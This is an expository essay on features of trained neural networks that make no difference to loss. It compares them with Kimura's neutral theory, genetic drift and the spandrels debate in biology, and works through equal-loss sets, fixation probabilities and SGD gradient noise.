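# Neutral theory and genetic drift as models for explaining features of trained networks that make no difference to loss

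## Features of a trained network that the loss does not settle

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to bring the function's outputs close to the ones its builders want, and the loss measures how far off the outputs are. A trained network could have had something else in place of many of its features, or nothing, at exactly the same loss. Researchers usually explain a feature, such as a neuron that responds to French text, by saying that it helps lower the loss, but that can't be why the network has these features. Evolutionary biologists have long faced a similar problem with traits and stretches of DNA that natural selection does not seem to explain, and they have built models that explain them largely by chance and history. Whether those models apply to trained networks depends on the details of how training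 works.

### Weights, loss and seeds

A network's basic units are neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and, in most networks, passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, write the whole network as f(θ, x), where θ stands for all the weights and x for the input. The loss measures how far f(θ, x) is from the correct answer. A language model, for instance, outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, describes the loss of such a model as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, averaged over many contexts. That average combines everything the model has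 to get right, from word frequency to grammar.

The standard way to lower the loss is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and SGD moves every weight a small step downhill:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The number η sets the step size. Computing the gradient over all the training data would be slow, so each step uses an estimate from a small random batch of examples. The difference between that estimate and the full gradient is called gradient noise. As *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) points out, the steps are large while the predictions are poor and shrink as the loss approaches its minimum.

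The starting weights and the batches are random, and a number called the seed determines them. Rerunning the training with only the seed changed usually produces different final weights.

Suppose two weight settings, A and B, have the same low loss, and a training run ends at A. The fact that SGD lowers the loss explains why the run went from a high loss to a low one, but not why it ended at A rather than B. The reason must be the starting point, the order of the data, the noise, or some property of A other than its loss.

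### The smallest example

Take a network with two weights, u and v, and no nonlinear function. Its output for an input x is u·v·x, and the target is x itself. With squared error, the loss is

L = m(uv − 1)²

where m is the average of x² over the training data. The loss is zero whenever uv = 1, so (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) are equally good, and so is (−2, −0.5). On a graph with u on one axis and v on the other, the solutions form a curve with two branches. This curve is an equal-loss set: a set of weight settings that all have the same loss, here the lowest possible.

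The slopes of the loss are 2m(uv − 1)v for u and 2m(uv − 1)u for v. Both are zero on the curve uv = 1, so a run without noise stops when it reaches the curve. The starting point determines where on the curve it stops. If the steps are very small, u² and v² change by equal amounts, so u² − v² stays constant throughout the run. A run that starts at (0.5, 0.5) therefore ends at (1, 1), while one that starts at (4, 0) ends very close to (4, 0.25).

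Large networks have far more of this freedom. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that when a network has more weights than training examples, its best solutions form curves or higher-dimensional surfaces rather than isolated points. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) states the theorem for a network with d weights, n examples and b output numbers per example, where the zero-loss set generically has dimension d − bn. Two weights and one single-output example give dimension 1, a curve. A million weights and ten thousand single-output examples would give dimension 990,000. The theorem assumes smooth neurons and squared error, may require an arbitrarily small change to the data, and does not guarantee that a zero-loss setting exists.

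*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) shows that when a network has just enough neurons to reach zero loss, its zero-loss solutions are separate points that differ only in the order of the neurons. Adding a single neuron to each layer joins all of these points into one connected set. Networks that never reach zero loss also have equal-loss sets, because reordering neurons along with their attached weights leaves the loss unchanged, whatever its level.

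### Three meanings of "no difference"

Two different weight settings may compute the same function on every possible input, including inputs outside the training data. All the pairs with uv = 1 do this, because multiplying u by some number and dividing v by the same number leaves the product unchanged. Zhao and colleagues list many such operations for realistic networks. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling the weights coming into a neuron and halving those going out leaves the function unchanged.

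Differences that do not affect the loss can still be visible in a network's hidden activity. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) studied networks with one hidden layer, that is, one layer of neurons between input and output. It proved that a broad class of function-preserving changes affects the hidden activity only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. These changes can still greatly alter a standard measure used to compare networks, a table of how alike the hidden layer's responses are for each pair of inputs. The tables could be nearly uncorrelated for networks that computed exactly the same function, and highly correlated for networks that computed different ones.

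Two networks are equal in a weaker sense when they agree on the training data but differ elsewhere. Consider a network with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained on data in which x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the target is their common value. The settings (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have zero loss, but given the new input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. Theiss and colleagues found a less artificial case with the XOR task, in which the correct output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Gradient descent from random starts produced six distinct two-neuron solutions, which fell into two families computing different functions. Such a difference is neutral with respect to the training loss, but it may matter a great deal to whoever uses the network.

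The phrase can also refer to a part that someone could remove without changing the loss. Researchers test for this by ablation, which means removing or silencing part of a trained network and seeing what changes. For example, removing a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero has no effect on the output. Removing a neuron is equivalent to setting its outgoing weights to zero, so a removable part also gives us two weight settings with equal loss, but the question is now why the part is there at all. A part may also look dispensable in an ablation only because another part does the same job. Trott describes silencing attention heads, components that control how much a language model draws on one word when it processes another. These heads seemed to help the model tell apart the senses of an ambiguous word ("marinated lamb" against "friendly lamb"). Performance dropped but did not collapse,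 especially in larger models, where several heads overlapped in what they did.

Solutions with equal loss can still differ in other quantities that training reduces. Builders often add a penalty on the size of the weights, so that SGD reduces the loss plus some multiple of u² + v². This sum is 2 at (1, 1) and about 16.06 at (4, 0.25), so the penalty favors (1, 1), although (−1, −1) still ties with it. Theiss and colleagues give conditions under which choosing the smallest weights that compute a given function leaves only one possible internal geometry, with each feature weighted by its contribution to the output. Whether a feature is neutral therefore depends on everything that training reduces, including any penalty.

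### Spandrels and just-so stories

Explaining a network's features by how they help lower the loss resembles adaptationism in biology, the view that natural selection is the important cause of organisms' traits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* distinguishes a claim about nature (selection suffices to explain most traits), a claim about what biology is for (explaining apparent design is its central task), and research advice (look for adaptation first). The advice can be sound even if the claim about nature is false. Similarly, guessing that a feature lowers the loss is a reasonable way to begin, but it fails as a general explanation because networks in an equal-loss set can have different features.

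Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, made the best-known attack on adaptationist habits. They complained that biologists divided organisms into traits, told an adaptive story about each, and replaced any story that failed with another of the same type. The spandrels in their title are four tapering triangular spaces in St Mark's in Venice, a by-product of resting a dome on rounded arches. The mosaics in them fit so well that a visitor might think the spaces were made for the mosaics.

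Gould and Lewontin criticised, among others, a study of mountain bluebirds by the biologist David Barash. Barash had put a stuffed male near two nests, once before the eggs were laid and twice after, and saw the resident males grow less aggressive each time. He took this as an adaptation against being cuckolded, a risk that ends once the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin replied that the birds might have recognised the dummy from before. Barash could have tested this by showing the dummy to a male for the first time after the eggs were laid.

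Gould and Lewontin accepted that selection matters, and one of their examples resembles the two-weight network. *Cerion* land snails on windy, rocky coasts in the Bahamas nearly always have white, thick, squat shells, for ordinary adaptive reasons. The snails develop such shells by two routes to whiteness, two to thickness and three to squatness, and all 12 combinations occur. Selection explains the shell's form, but Gould and Lewontin saw no point in asking why one island's combination was better than another's, because they attributed the difference to history.

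Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, made a similar complaint about interpretability, the field that tries to work out what happens inside trained networks. Her 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, criticised methods that examine only the finished model. She argued that a pattern in the model may be a side effect of training or a leftover from an early stage of it, and that a researcher who never looks at the training can easily invent a purpose for the pattern. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, she adds that ablation does not solve the problem, because removing a useless part may still do damage if other parts have become entangled with it, and a part that the finished network can do without may have been necessary for reaching the final solution.

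Saphra's example is BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Some of its attention heads link words to their grammatical partners, such as a verb to its object. Earlier researchers had seen this pattern and found that removing these heads hurt performance more than removing others. But Saphra reports that across 25 models trained with different seeds, the strength of the pattern did not correlate significantly with the loss or with scores on a grammar test. On that evidence, the heads might have been spandrels.

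Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues then studied the training itself in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). The pattern appeared abruptly after about 20,000 steps, and a jump in grammatical ability followed. They also trained models with an extra penalty on attention between grammatical neighbours. After 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds, the ordinary models had a loss of 1.77 and a grammar score of 0.74, compared with 2.02 and 0.67 for the models with the penalty. The pattern therefore appears not to be neutral, though the penalty may have blocked other uses of the same attention. Rewarding the pattern throughout training also raised the loss, to 2.39.

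Some neurons in image classifiers, called selective neurons, respond strongly to one class, such as cats. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra recounts that performance improved when researchers prevented these neurons from forming, even though they seem useful for classification. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite later work that traced them to an early stage of training.

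Better tests on finished models would help, but they can fail too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined a method that matches directions in a network's internal activity to the steps of an algorithm and checks the match by intervention. In tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, the method identified spurious features. Saphra's claim is moderate, since she accepts that a finished model is enough to show that a neuron responds to some property, and that watching training cannot establish causes without experiments.

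### Three models from biology

Some researchers doubt that a process as random as training can have a useful theory. Biderman and colleagues answer that genetics has successfully analysed highly random processes. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* goes further and counts SGD as a kind of selection, with fitness equal to minus the loss, while acknowledging the objection that the gradient directs the changes. For features at equal loss, matching fitness to loss is easy, but whether chance works the same way in training and in evolution still needs checking.

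Three biological models might explain features that the loss does not settle. Kimura's neutral theory, which dates from 1968, explains how one variant can replace others that are just as good. In a finite population, genetic drift (change in the frequencies of variants through accidents of sampling) can carry a variant to fixation, the point at which it has replaced all the others. The theory of neutral networks explains how a population's genotypes can change greatly while its traits stay the same. In biology, a neutral network is a set of genotypes that produce the same phenotype and are linked by single mutations, so a population can travel a long way through it without changing its traits. Constructive neutral evolution explains needless complexity. Neutral changes make parts depend on one another until the organism cannot do without them, even though it works no better than before.

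## How Kimura's neutral theory explains

In 1968 the geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed that most changes that accumulate in DNA and proteins as species evolve make no difference to survival or reproduction and spread by chance. The idea was radical because biologists in the 1950s and 1960s attributed almost all evolutionary change to natural selection, as Jensen, Payseur and colleagues recall in *The importance of the Neutral Theory in 1968 and 50 years on* (2019).

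The idea that chance could change a population is older than Kimura's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* traces it to John Gulick, who noticed in 1873 that snails living in very similar conditions could look very different. In 1921 A.C. and A.L. Hagedoorn pointed to traits too trivial for selection to explain, such as the arrangement of small hairs on the seeds of some cereals. They argued that such traits can become uniform across a species because only a small fraction of each generation become parents. Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher then put the idea into mathematical form. They disagreed about how much drift mattered in nature, though apparently not about what it was. Later philosophers have disagreed about both.

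### Drawing gene copies at random

A common illustration of drift is drawing balls blindfolded from an urn of coloured balls. The proportions of colours in a large sample will be close to those in the urn, while those in a small sample may be far off. The Wright–Fisher model applies this to genes. Most animals carry two copies of each gene, so a population of N individuals has 2N copies. The model keeps N constant and makes each new generation by drawing 2N copies at random from the previous one. Each copy goes back after it is drawn, so some copies leave several descendants and others leave none. All copies have the same chance at every draw, whichever variant they are.

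Suppose that a fraction p of the copies are of variant A. On average the next generation will contain the same fraction, but any single generation will probably miss it by a little. The number of A copies follows the same distribution as the number of heads in 2N tosses of a biased coin, so the variance of the new frequency (its average squared distance from p) is

p(1 − p)/2N

The square root of this is the size of a typical change. For a variant at 50%, it is about 0.35 percentage points per generation in a population of 10,000 and about 11 percentage points in a population of 10.

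Each draw starts from the frequency produced by the previous one, so the frequency has no tendency to return to its original value. The changes add up until the frequency reaches 0 or 1, where they stop because the urn holds only one variant. Without new mutations, every population in the model ends in one of these two states.

The model also gives the rate at which variety disappears. Two copies drawn at random from the new generation descend from the same copy in the previous generation with probability 1/(2N), in which case they are identical. Otherwise they are as likely to differ as two copies from the previous generation were. The probability that two random copies differ, which biologists call heterozygosity, therefore falls on average by a fraction 1/(2N) each generation. Heterozygosity halves in about 14,000 generations in a population of 10,000 and in about 14 generations in a population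 of 10.

### Why the population size cancels out

A new mutation begins as one of the 2N copies of a gene in the population. In a large population, it has about a 37% chance of leaving no copies in the next generation. Lines of descent die out and never return, so eventually every copy in the population will descend from one of the copies present today. Without selection, each of today's 2N copies is equally likely to be that ancestor. A new neutral mutation therefore has a 1/(2N) probability of reaching fixation, which is 0.00005 in a population of 10,000.

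Let μ be the probability that a given copy of a gene mutates in one generation, and assume for now that all mutations are neutral. The population then produces 2Nμ new mutations per generation. Multiplying this by the chance that each one fixes gives the substitution rate, the number of mutations per generation that start on their way to replacing everything else:

2Nμ × 1/2N = μ

Population size cancels out of the substitution rate. If the neutral mutation rate μ is 0.00001, a population of 10,000 produces one new mutation every five generations, and each has a 0.00005 chance of spreading through the whole population. A population of a million produces 20 per generation, but each has a chance of only 0.0000005. Both populations average one substitution per 100,000 generations. Successful mutations take longer to spread in the larger population (about 4N generations on average), which delays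 substitutions but does not make them rarer.

The amount of variation within a population, unlike the substitution rate, does depend on N. Drift removes a fraction 1/2N of the heterozygosity H in each generation. Mutation adds to it, because two identical copies become different if either of them mutates, which has a probability of about 2μ. If every mutation creates a variant that the population did not have before, the gains and losses balance when

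H = 4Nμ/(1 + 4Nμ)

With μ at 0.00001 again, two random copies differ 29% of the time in a population of 10,000, and 98% of the time in a population of a million. So for the same mutations, the theory predicts both how fast species diverge and how varied each species is.

This simplicity helped make the theory popular. Matthew Hahn, one of its main critics, notes in Quanta Magazine's *Neutral Theory of Evolution Challenged by Evidence for DNA Selection* (2018) that a biologist can apply a neutral model without knowing how strong selection is or whether mutations interact.

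### When selection is too weak to matter

Kimura also calculated the chance of fixation for mutations that do affect fitness. In his model, individuals with one copy of a mutation leave on average 1 + s times as many offspring as individuals without it, and those with two copies leave 1 + 2s times as many. The advantage s is negative for a harmful mutation.

Write u(p) for the probability that a variant at frequency p eventually fixes. In one generation, selection raises p by about s·p(1 − p), and drift adds a random change with variance p(1 − p)/2N. The probability of eventual fixation today must equal the average of what it will be one generation later. For small changes, this means that

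s·p(1 − p)·u′(p) + [p(1 − p)/4N]·u″(p) = 0

where u′ and u″ are the first and second derivatives of u. The factor p(1 − p) cancels, leaving u″ = −4Ns·u′. A variant at frequency 0 can't fix and one at frequency 1 already has, so u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, and the solution is

u(p) = (1 − e^(−4Nsp))/(1 − e^(−4Ns))

For a new mutation, p is 1/2N, and Kimura's formula follows:

probability of fixation = (1 − e^(−2s))/(1 − e^(−4Ns))

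As s approaches zero, this approaches 1/2N, in agreement with the argument from ancestors. For a population of 10,000 it gives these values:

| s | Probability of fixation | Compared with a neutral mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 40 times as likely |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 4 times as likely |
| 0.000001 | 0.000051 | 2% likelier |
| 0 | 0.00005 | equal |
| −0.000001 | 0.000049 | 2% less likely |
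| −0.0001 | 0.0000037 | 7% as likely |
| −0.001 | below 10⁻²⁰ | practically impossible |

An advantage of 0.001 means one extra offspring per thousand. It makes a mutation 40 times as likely to reach fixation as a neutral one, yet the population still loses 998 out of every 1,000 such mutations, nearly all of them while they are rare. An advantage of one in a million barely changes the chance of fixation, because random sampling affects the mutation's frequency far more than selection does. Biologists call such mutations effectively neutral.

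The usual threshold, given by Palazzo and Kejiou (2022) in *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology*, is that a mutation is effectively neutral when the absolute value of s is below 1/Ne. Ne is the effective population size, meaning the size of an idealised population that would drift as fast as the real one. It is usually much smaller than the number of living individuals. For humans, they give an estimate of about 10,000, which puts the threshold at 0.0001. The threshold isn't sharp, since a harmful mutation exactly at it still has 7% of a neutral mutation's chance of fixation, as the table shows.

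Tomoko Ohta, who worked with Kimura, developed the consequences in her nearly neutral theory of 1973. By Kimura's formula, a slightly harmful mutation with s = −0.0001 is 81% as likely to become fixed as a neutral one in a population of 1,000, 7% as likely in a population of 10,000, and practically 0% as likely in a population of 100,000. The same mutation can therefore be effectively neutral in a rare species and clearly harmful in a common one. Species with small effective populations should accumulate more slightly harmful mutations, and the substitution rate is independent of population size only for strictly neutral mutations.

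Biologists call two variants neutral when the difference in fitness between them is small compared with the effects of chance. This is a looser standard than the one met in the two-weight network, where (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) had exactly the same loss.

### What Kimura, King and Jukes argued from

By the mid-1960s biologists could compare proteins directly. Emile Zuckerkandl and Linus Pauling found that the number of differences between two species' haemoglobins rose with the time since their common ancestor, a regularity biologists later called the molecular clock. Jack Hubby and Richard Lewontin found that proteins differed far more between individuals of the same species than most models predicted.

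Kimura argued in 1968 that genomes change too fast for selection to have caused most of the changes. When selection replaces one variant with another, carriers of the old variant must die early or leave fewer offspring. J.B.S. Haldane had calculated in 1957 how fast a population could make such replacements. Kimura extrapolated from the few proteins with known rates of change to the whole genome, and the resulting rate far exceeded Haldane's limit. Neutral changes don't require these early deaths or lost offspring, so the rate was possible if most of the changes were neutral.

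This argument has not held up well. In *The Neutral Theory in Light of Natural Selection*, a 2018 article for the theory's fiftieth anniversary, Kern and Hahn point out that Kimura assumed about 4 billion protein-coding sites in a genome, when even the largest genomes have closer to 30 million. Correcting that number alone would have removed the conflict. Haldane's limit was also doubtful. In 1971 Joseph Felsenstein rederived the cost of selection and found that the maximum rate of adaptation could vary by orders of magnitude, depending on how common a beneficial variant was when the environment changed and how many offspring each parent had.

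Jack King and Thomas Jukes reached a similar conclusion to Kimura's in 1969, largely from biochemical evidence, which Palazzo and Kejiou summarise. Proteins changed mostly in regions that mattered less, such as those outside the part of an enzyme that catalyses the reaction. The changes usually swapped one amino acid for a chemically similar one and rarely altered what the protein did. Proteins with fundamental roles in the cell changed more slowly than others. If adaptation had caused most of these changes, one would expect more of them in places where they affected function.

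The pattern that King and Jukes described depends on purifying selection, which has a large role in the neutral theory. The population geneticist Parul Johri makes this point in Quanta Magazine's *How Neutral Theory Altered Ideas About Biodiversity*: "Kimura never said everything is neutral". As Jensen and colleagues state it, the theory holds that most new mutations either are too harmful to have much chance of fixing or are under such weak selection that drift can fix them. If a fraction f of the mutations in a gene are effectively neutral and selection removes the rest, the substitution rate is fμ instead of μ. A gene in which 90% of mutations are harmful will therefore change at a tenth of the rate of a pseudogene, a broken copy of a gene in which almost any mutation is harmless. Sequencing later confirmed that pseudogenes and other stretches with little function do change faster. Biologists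 today use this reasoning from the neutral theory when they infer that part of a protein must be important because it is nearly the same in many species.

In 1971 Kimura and Ohta presented the steady pace of the molecular clock as probably the best evidence for the theory. If the neutral substitution rate is μ, the clock is steady as long as μ is. But μ is a rate per generation, so species with short generations should change faster per year unless they also mutate less in each generation. Kern and Hahn reply that data from more proteins and better analyses soon showed that the clock was much less regular than it had seemed.

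### The dispute over selection

Kern and Hahn concluded that the evidence had overwhelmingly refuted the neutral theory. They accept that neutral mutations exist and that large parts of many genomes have no function, since rival theories accept both. They reject the claims that the differences between species come from neutral substitutions instead of adaptation, and that variation within a species is neutral and close to the balance between mutation and drift.

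They cite studies of fruit flies against the first claim. These studies compared variation within species with the differences between species, and estimated that selection had fixed about half of all amino acid substitutions. The overall estimate for humans was zero, but later work found widespread signs of positive selection in human genes that interact with pathogens.

Their case against the second claim is that selection on one mutation also affects the variants near it, because offspring usually inherit neighbouring stretches of a chromosome together. When a beneficial mutation spreads, the variants next to it spread too, and competing variants disappear. Selection against a harmful mutation also removes the variants beside it. Recombination, the exchange of segments between paired chromosomes, gradually breaks up these associations. If selection on neighbours matters, regions with little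 recombination should contain less variation, and biologists have found this pattern in almost every species they have examined. Kern and Hahn infer that selection affects almost every part of every genome.

Jensen and colleagues replied in 2019 that the fruit-fly estimates are uncertain and mostly concern protein-coding DNA, which makes up less than 2% of the human genome. They also suggested that recombination may itself cause mutations, which would explain part of its association with variation. Kern and Hahn had already considered this possibility. If recombination caused mutations, regions with more of it should also differ more between species, and a 1992 study of fruit flies found no such relationship.

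Jensen and colleagues' most important reply is that selection on neighbouring sites doesn't change a neutral mutation's chance of fixation. A neutral mutation is equally likely to arise on any copy of the chromosome, whether or not selection will favour that copy. Averaged over all the copies, its chance of fixation is still 1/2N, so the neutral substitution rate is still μ. Selection on neighbouring sites does reduce a region's effective population size, so more of the mutations there are effectively neutral. They therefore count this effect as further evidence for the importance of drift.

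This reply defends the prediction about rates better than the prediction about variation. The formula for H used a single population size for the whole genome, so it fails if selection has recently removed more variation from some regions than from others. Jensen and colleagues accept that a realistic model must include purifying selection, its effects on neighbouring sites and the population's history, and they present such a model as an extension of Kimura's theory. Kern and Hahn want a model with many of the same components, but consider it a replacement for the theory.

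Part of the disagreement is about what "neutral theory" covers, and de Jong, van Oosterhout and colleagues complain that different readings have hampered the debate. The ambiguity also affects how to interpret the numbers. Palazzo and Kejiou report that less than 10% of the human genome is under selection, while Harris, in *Neutral Evolution*, writes that only 5% of it evolves neutrally. These figures are compatible because most sites can have no effect on fitness themselves while their variation still reflects selection nearby, or biases in how cells copy DNA during recombination.

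Biologists also disagree about how much adaptation they can infer from the data. In *Two decades of suspect evidence for adaptive molecular evolution*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers have often mistaken changes in the strength of purifying selection for positive selection. If so, the estimates that Kern and Hahn rely on may be too high.

Chen and Zhang (2020), in *Antagonistic pleiotropy conceals molecular adaptations in changing environments*, argue that adaptation may be more common than low rates of protein change suggest. When organisms evolve in constant laboratory conditions, mutations that alter proteins typically accumulate faster than mutations that leave them unchanged, which is a sign of adaptation. Comparisons of natural genomes almost always show the opposite. Chen and Zhang attribute the difference to antagonistic pleiotropy, which here means that a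 mutation is beneficial in one environment and harmful in another. When a mutation with an advantage of 0.001 spreads from a single copy to fixation in a population of 10,000, it takes roughly 8,500 generations on average. If the environment changes before then and the advantage becomes a disadvantage, selection will remove the mutation, and a later comparison of species will show no trace of it.

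### Two populations that fix different traits

None of these arguments addresses why a particular variant won. Matthen and Ariew (2002), in *Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection*, discuss this problem using two similar populations under the same selection pressures. Both contain traits T and T′, and T is somewhat fitter, but T reaches fixation in one population and T′ in the other.

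Matthen and Ariew argue that the explanation may well be the same in both cases. They compare it to tossing a fair coin four times. Two heads are more likely than four, but the coin and the way of tossing it explain both results equally, and chance is not a further factor that produces four heads. Likewise, they say, biologists should not describe drift as an extra force that pushed the second population towards T′.

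In populations of 100 where both traits start at 50% and T has a fitness advantage of 0.001, Kimura's formula gives T about a 55% chance of fixing and T′ about a 45% chance. These probabilities are the same for the population where T won and the one where it lost. If the traits are equally fit, each has a 50% chance. The theory still predicts that one trait will replace the other, after about 280 generations on average, but it gives no reason for one to win rather than the other.

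Christopher Stephens replied in 2004 that drift is both a force and a cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that critics had confused drift with its results. Drift is the process of sampling without regard to the differences between variants. In a population of a given size, it is equally strong whether the outcome is close to expectation or far from it, since a probabilistic cause can have different outcomes. Stephens adds that drift has a direction, since it eliminates heterozygosity, and that it makes a difference, because evolutionary change is more probable in small populations than in large ones. He therefore thinks biologists can sensibly discuss how important drift was in one or more populations, but not in the life of an individual.

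Robert Brandon objected that eliminating heterozygosity is not a direction in the required sense. If two variants start out equally common, we know that one will fix but not which. He compared this to being told that a force of 20 newtons is acting on an object, without being told its direction.

The Wright–Fisher model supports each of them on a different quantity. Average heterozygosity is multiplied by 1 − 1/(2N) each generation, so it falls as predictably as Stephens says. The average frequency of a neutral variant doesn't change, so the model doesn't predict which variant will become fixed. If two equally fit traits start at 50% in each of a hundred identical populations, the theory explains why every population loses its variation and why roughly half fix each trait, but not why a particular population fixed one trait rather than the other.

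Someone who had watched every birth and death in that population could explain why T′ won by listing all the accidents that led to it. Matthen and Ariew imagine two animals, one with better eyesight. The one with worse eyesight might fall off a cliff, or lightning might kill the one with better eyesight. The list of such accidents would be different for every population, and evolutionary theory leaves it out in order to find causes that change the probabilities.

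The land snail *Cepaea nemoralis* has pink, brown or yellow shells, and the most common colour varies from one population to another. Maxime Lamotte studied more than 900 populations in the 1950s. He accepted that camouflage gave some colours an advantage, but thought that chance differences among the first snails to settle a place also mattered considerably. These chance differences can explain why populations in similar surroundings differ in colour, but to explain why a particular population is mostly pink, a biologist would have to know which snails happened to settle there. Similarly, a neutral theory of trained networks might predict how often runs with different seeds produce a certain feature, but to explain the feature in one network, a researcher would have to look at that run's starting weights and batches.

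## Gradient noise compared with sampling in a population

The random choice of batches looks more like genetic drift than any other chance event in training does. SGD samples a few examples at each step, much as chance determines which gene copies reach the next generation, and in both cases a larger sample reduces random variation. But SGD samples the data it uses to adjust a single set of weights, whereas reproduction samples the variants themselves.

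### The size of gradient noise

Write w for the list of all the weights, and gᵢ for the gradient of the loss on training example i alone. The full gradient g is the average of gᵢ over all n examples. SGD draws a batch of B examples and takes the step

new w = w − η × (average of gᵢ over the batch)

The gradient noise, which is the batch average minus g, is zero on average, because every example has the same chance in the draw. Its spread is a covariance matrix, a table with one row and one column for each weight. Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, give it as

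C = (1/B) × [(1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ − ggᵀ]

The bracket is the covariance of the per-example gradients. Its diagonal entries measure how much the slope for each weight varies between examples, and its off-diagonal entries measure how the slopes for two weights vary together. SGD multiplies the gradient by η, so the noise in one step moves the weights by a random amount with covariance η²C. Quadrupling the batch size halves the typical size of this movement.

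Suppose we train the earlier two-weight network, with output u·v·x and target x, on x = 1 and x = 2, with one example per batch. At u = v = 0.5, the slope for each weight is −0.75 when x = 1 and −3 when x = 2. The average is −1.875, so the noise is 1.125 up or down. At u = v = 0.9, the noise is only 0.51. *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* (2019) points out that gradient noise depends on the weights, even though the sampling of examples does not.

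Like the variance of gradient noise, the variance of drift, p(1 − p)/2N, is a variance divided by a sample size. If each copy of variant A counts as 1 and every other copy as 0, then p(1 − p) is the variance among the gene copies, and 2N is the size of the sample. The variance being divided is among competing variants in drift and among training examples in gradient noise, and most of the other differences follow from this.

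| | Genetic drift (Wright–Fisher model) | Gradient noise (one SGD run) |
|---|---|---|
| What chance draws | 2N gene copies from the previous generation | B examples from the training data |
| What passes to the next round | The variants of the copies in the sample | All the weights, slightly changed |
| Number of lineages | 2N at the start, of which one survives | One throughout |
| What sets the strength of the noise | Population size and the frequencies of the variants | Batch size, step size and the differences between per-example gradients |
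| What reaches fixation | One variant, once the others have died out | Nothing, because the weights have no rivals to replace |
| What happens when the alternatives are equal | Frequencies wander until one variant remains | The weights stop if the network fits every example exactly, and otherwise keep jittering |

In the Wright–Fisher model, each generation is sampled from the previous one, so chance changes in one generation alter the odds in the next. SGD always samples from the same training data, so an example that misses one batch is just as likely to appear later. Chance in the sampling affects the weights instead.

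### Equal variants and exact fits

Ziyin and colleagues prove that the gradient noise is zero when a network fits every training example exactly, so that its loss is zero. The loss on a single example is never negative, so the average can be zero only if the loss on every example is zero. Each example's loss is then at its minimum, where its gradient gᵢ is zero. Since every gᵢ is zero, C is also zero, and the weights stay where they are whichever batch SGD draws.

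Batch noise vanishes at an exact fit, so in the two-weight network it can't move a run that has reached the curve uv = 1, whether at (1, 1) or at (4, 0.25). By contrast, equal fitness doesn't weaken genetic drift, so the frequencies of two equally fit variants in a finite population keep drifting until one variant is gone.

For regression with squared error, the average squared size of the gradient noise is at most a constant times the loss, according to *A Theoretical Analysis of Noise Geometry in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023). The noise therefore fades as the loss approaches zero.

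The noise persists in the many networks that never fit their data exactly. A language model can't reach zero loss if the same context has different continuations in its training data, because it would have to give each of them a probability of 1. Ziyin and colleagues show that a penalty on the size of the weights also preserves some noise. In the example with x = 1 and x = 2, adding 0.25(u² + v²) to the loss moves the best solutions from uv = 1 to uv = 0.9. The network then misses its targets slightly, and the two examples have different gradients again.

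Label noise has a similar effect if each step adds fresh random errors to the targets, since no weight setting can match them all. If the errors are a permanent part of the data, a large enough network may memorise them, and the noise then vanishes. When the two-weight network is on the curve uv = 1, an example whose target contains an error ε has slopes −2εxv for u and −2εxu for v. These slopes push the weights at right angles to the curve, and later steps bring them back. Label noise therefore never pushes the network directly from one solution to an equally good one, which is what drift does to a population. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) shows that the repeated pushes do move the weights slowly along such a set of solutions, but in a systematic direction, unlike drift.

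### Whether gradient noise counts as drift

Whether gradient noise resembles drift depends partly on what "drift" means. In the account John Beatty proposed in 1984 and Hodge and Millstein later developed, drift is indiscriminate sampling. Sampling is indiscriminate when heritable differences between entities, such as organisms or gametes, play no part in causing some to reproduce more than others. If the differences do play a part, the process is selection.

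SGD meets half of this definition. It draws examples indiscriminately, but examples do not reproduce. The weights carry over from one step to the next, but there is only one set of them, so there are no heritable differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly objects to a popular illustration of drift, in which lightning kills one of two identical twins, because the twins have no heritable differences.

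The neurons in a network vary, as do training runs with different seeds, but neither group is a population in the evolutionary sense. A successful neuron doesn't leave copies that replace other neurons, and no run inherits anything from another. The runs are more like separate populations, each with its own history.

In 2002, Walsh, Lewens and Ariew defined drift more permissively, as a difference between what happens and what the fitnesses in the population predict, whatever process produced it. Mohan Matthen later defined it even more generally, as a departure from expected values. The full gradient is the expected value of the batch gradient, so gradient noise would qualify if "expected" could refer to a step in weight space instead of a change in a population. This definition makes the analogy easy to state but much less informative, since rounding errors in the computer would also count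 as drift. It also doesn't help when the network fits the data exactly, because the batch gradient then equals the full gradient and there is no departure to explain.

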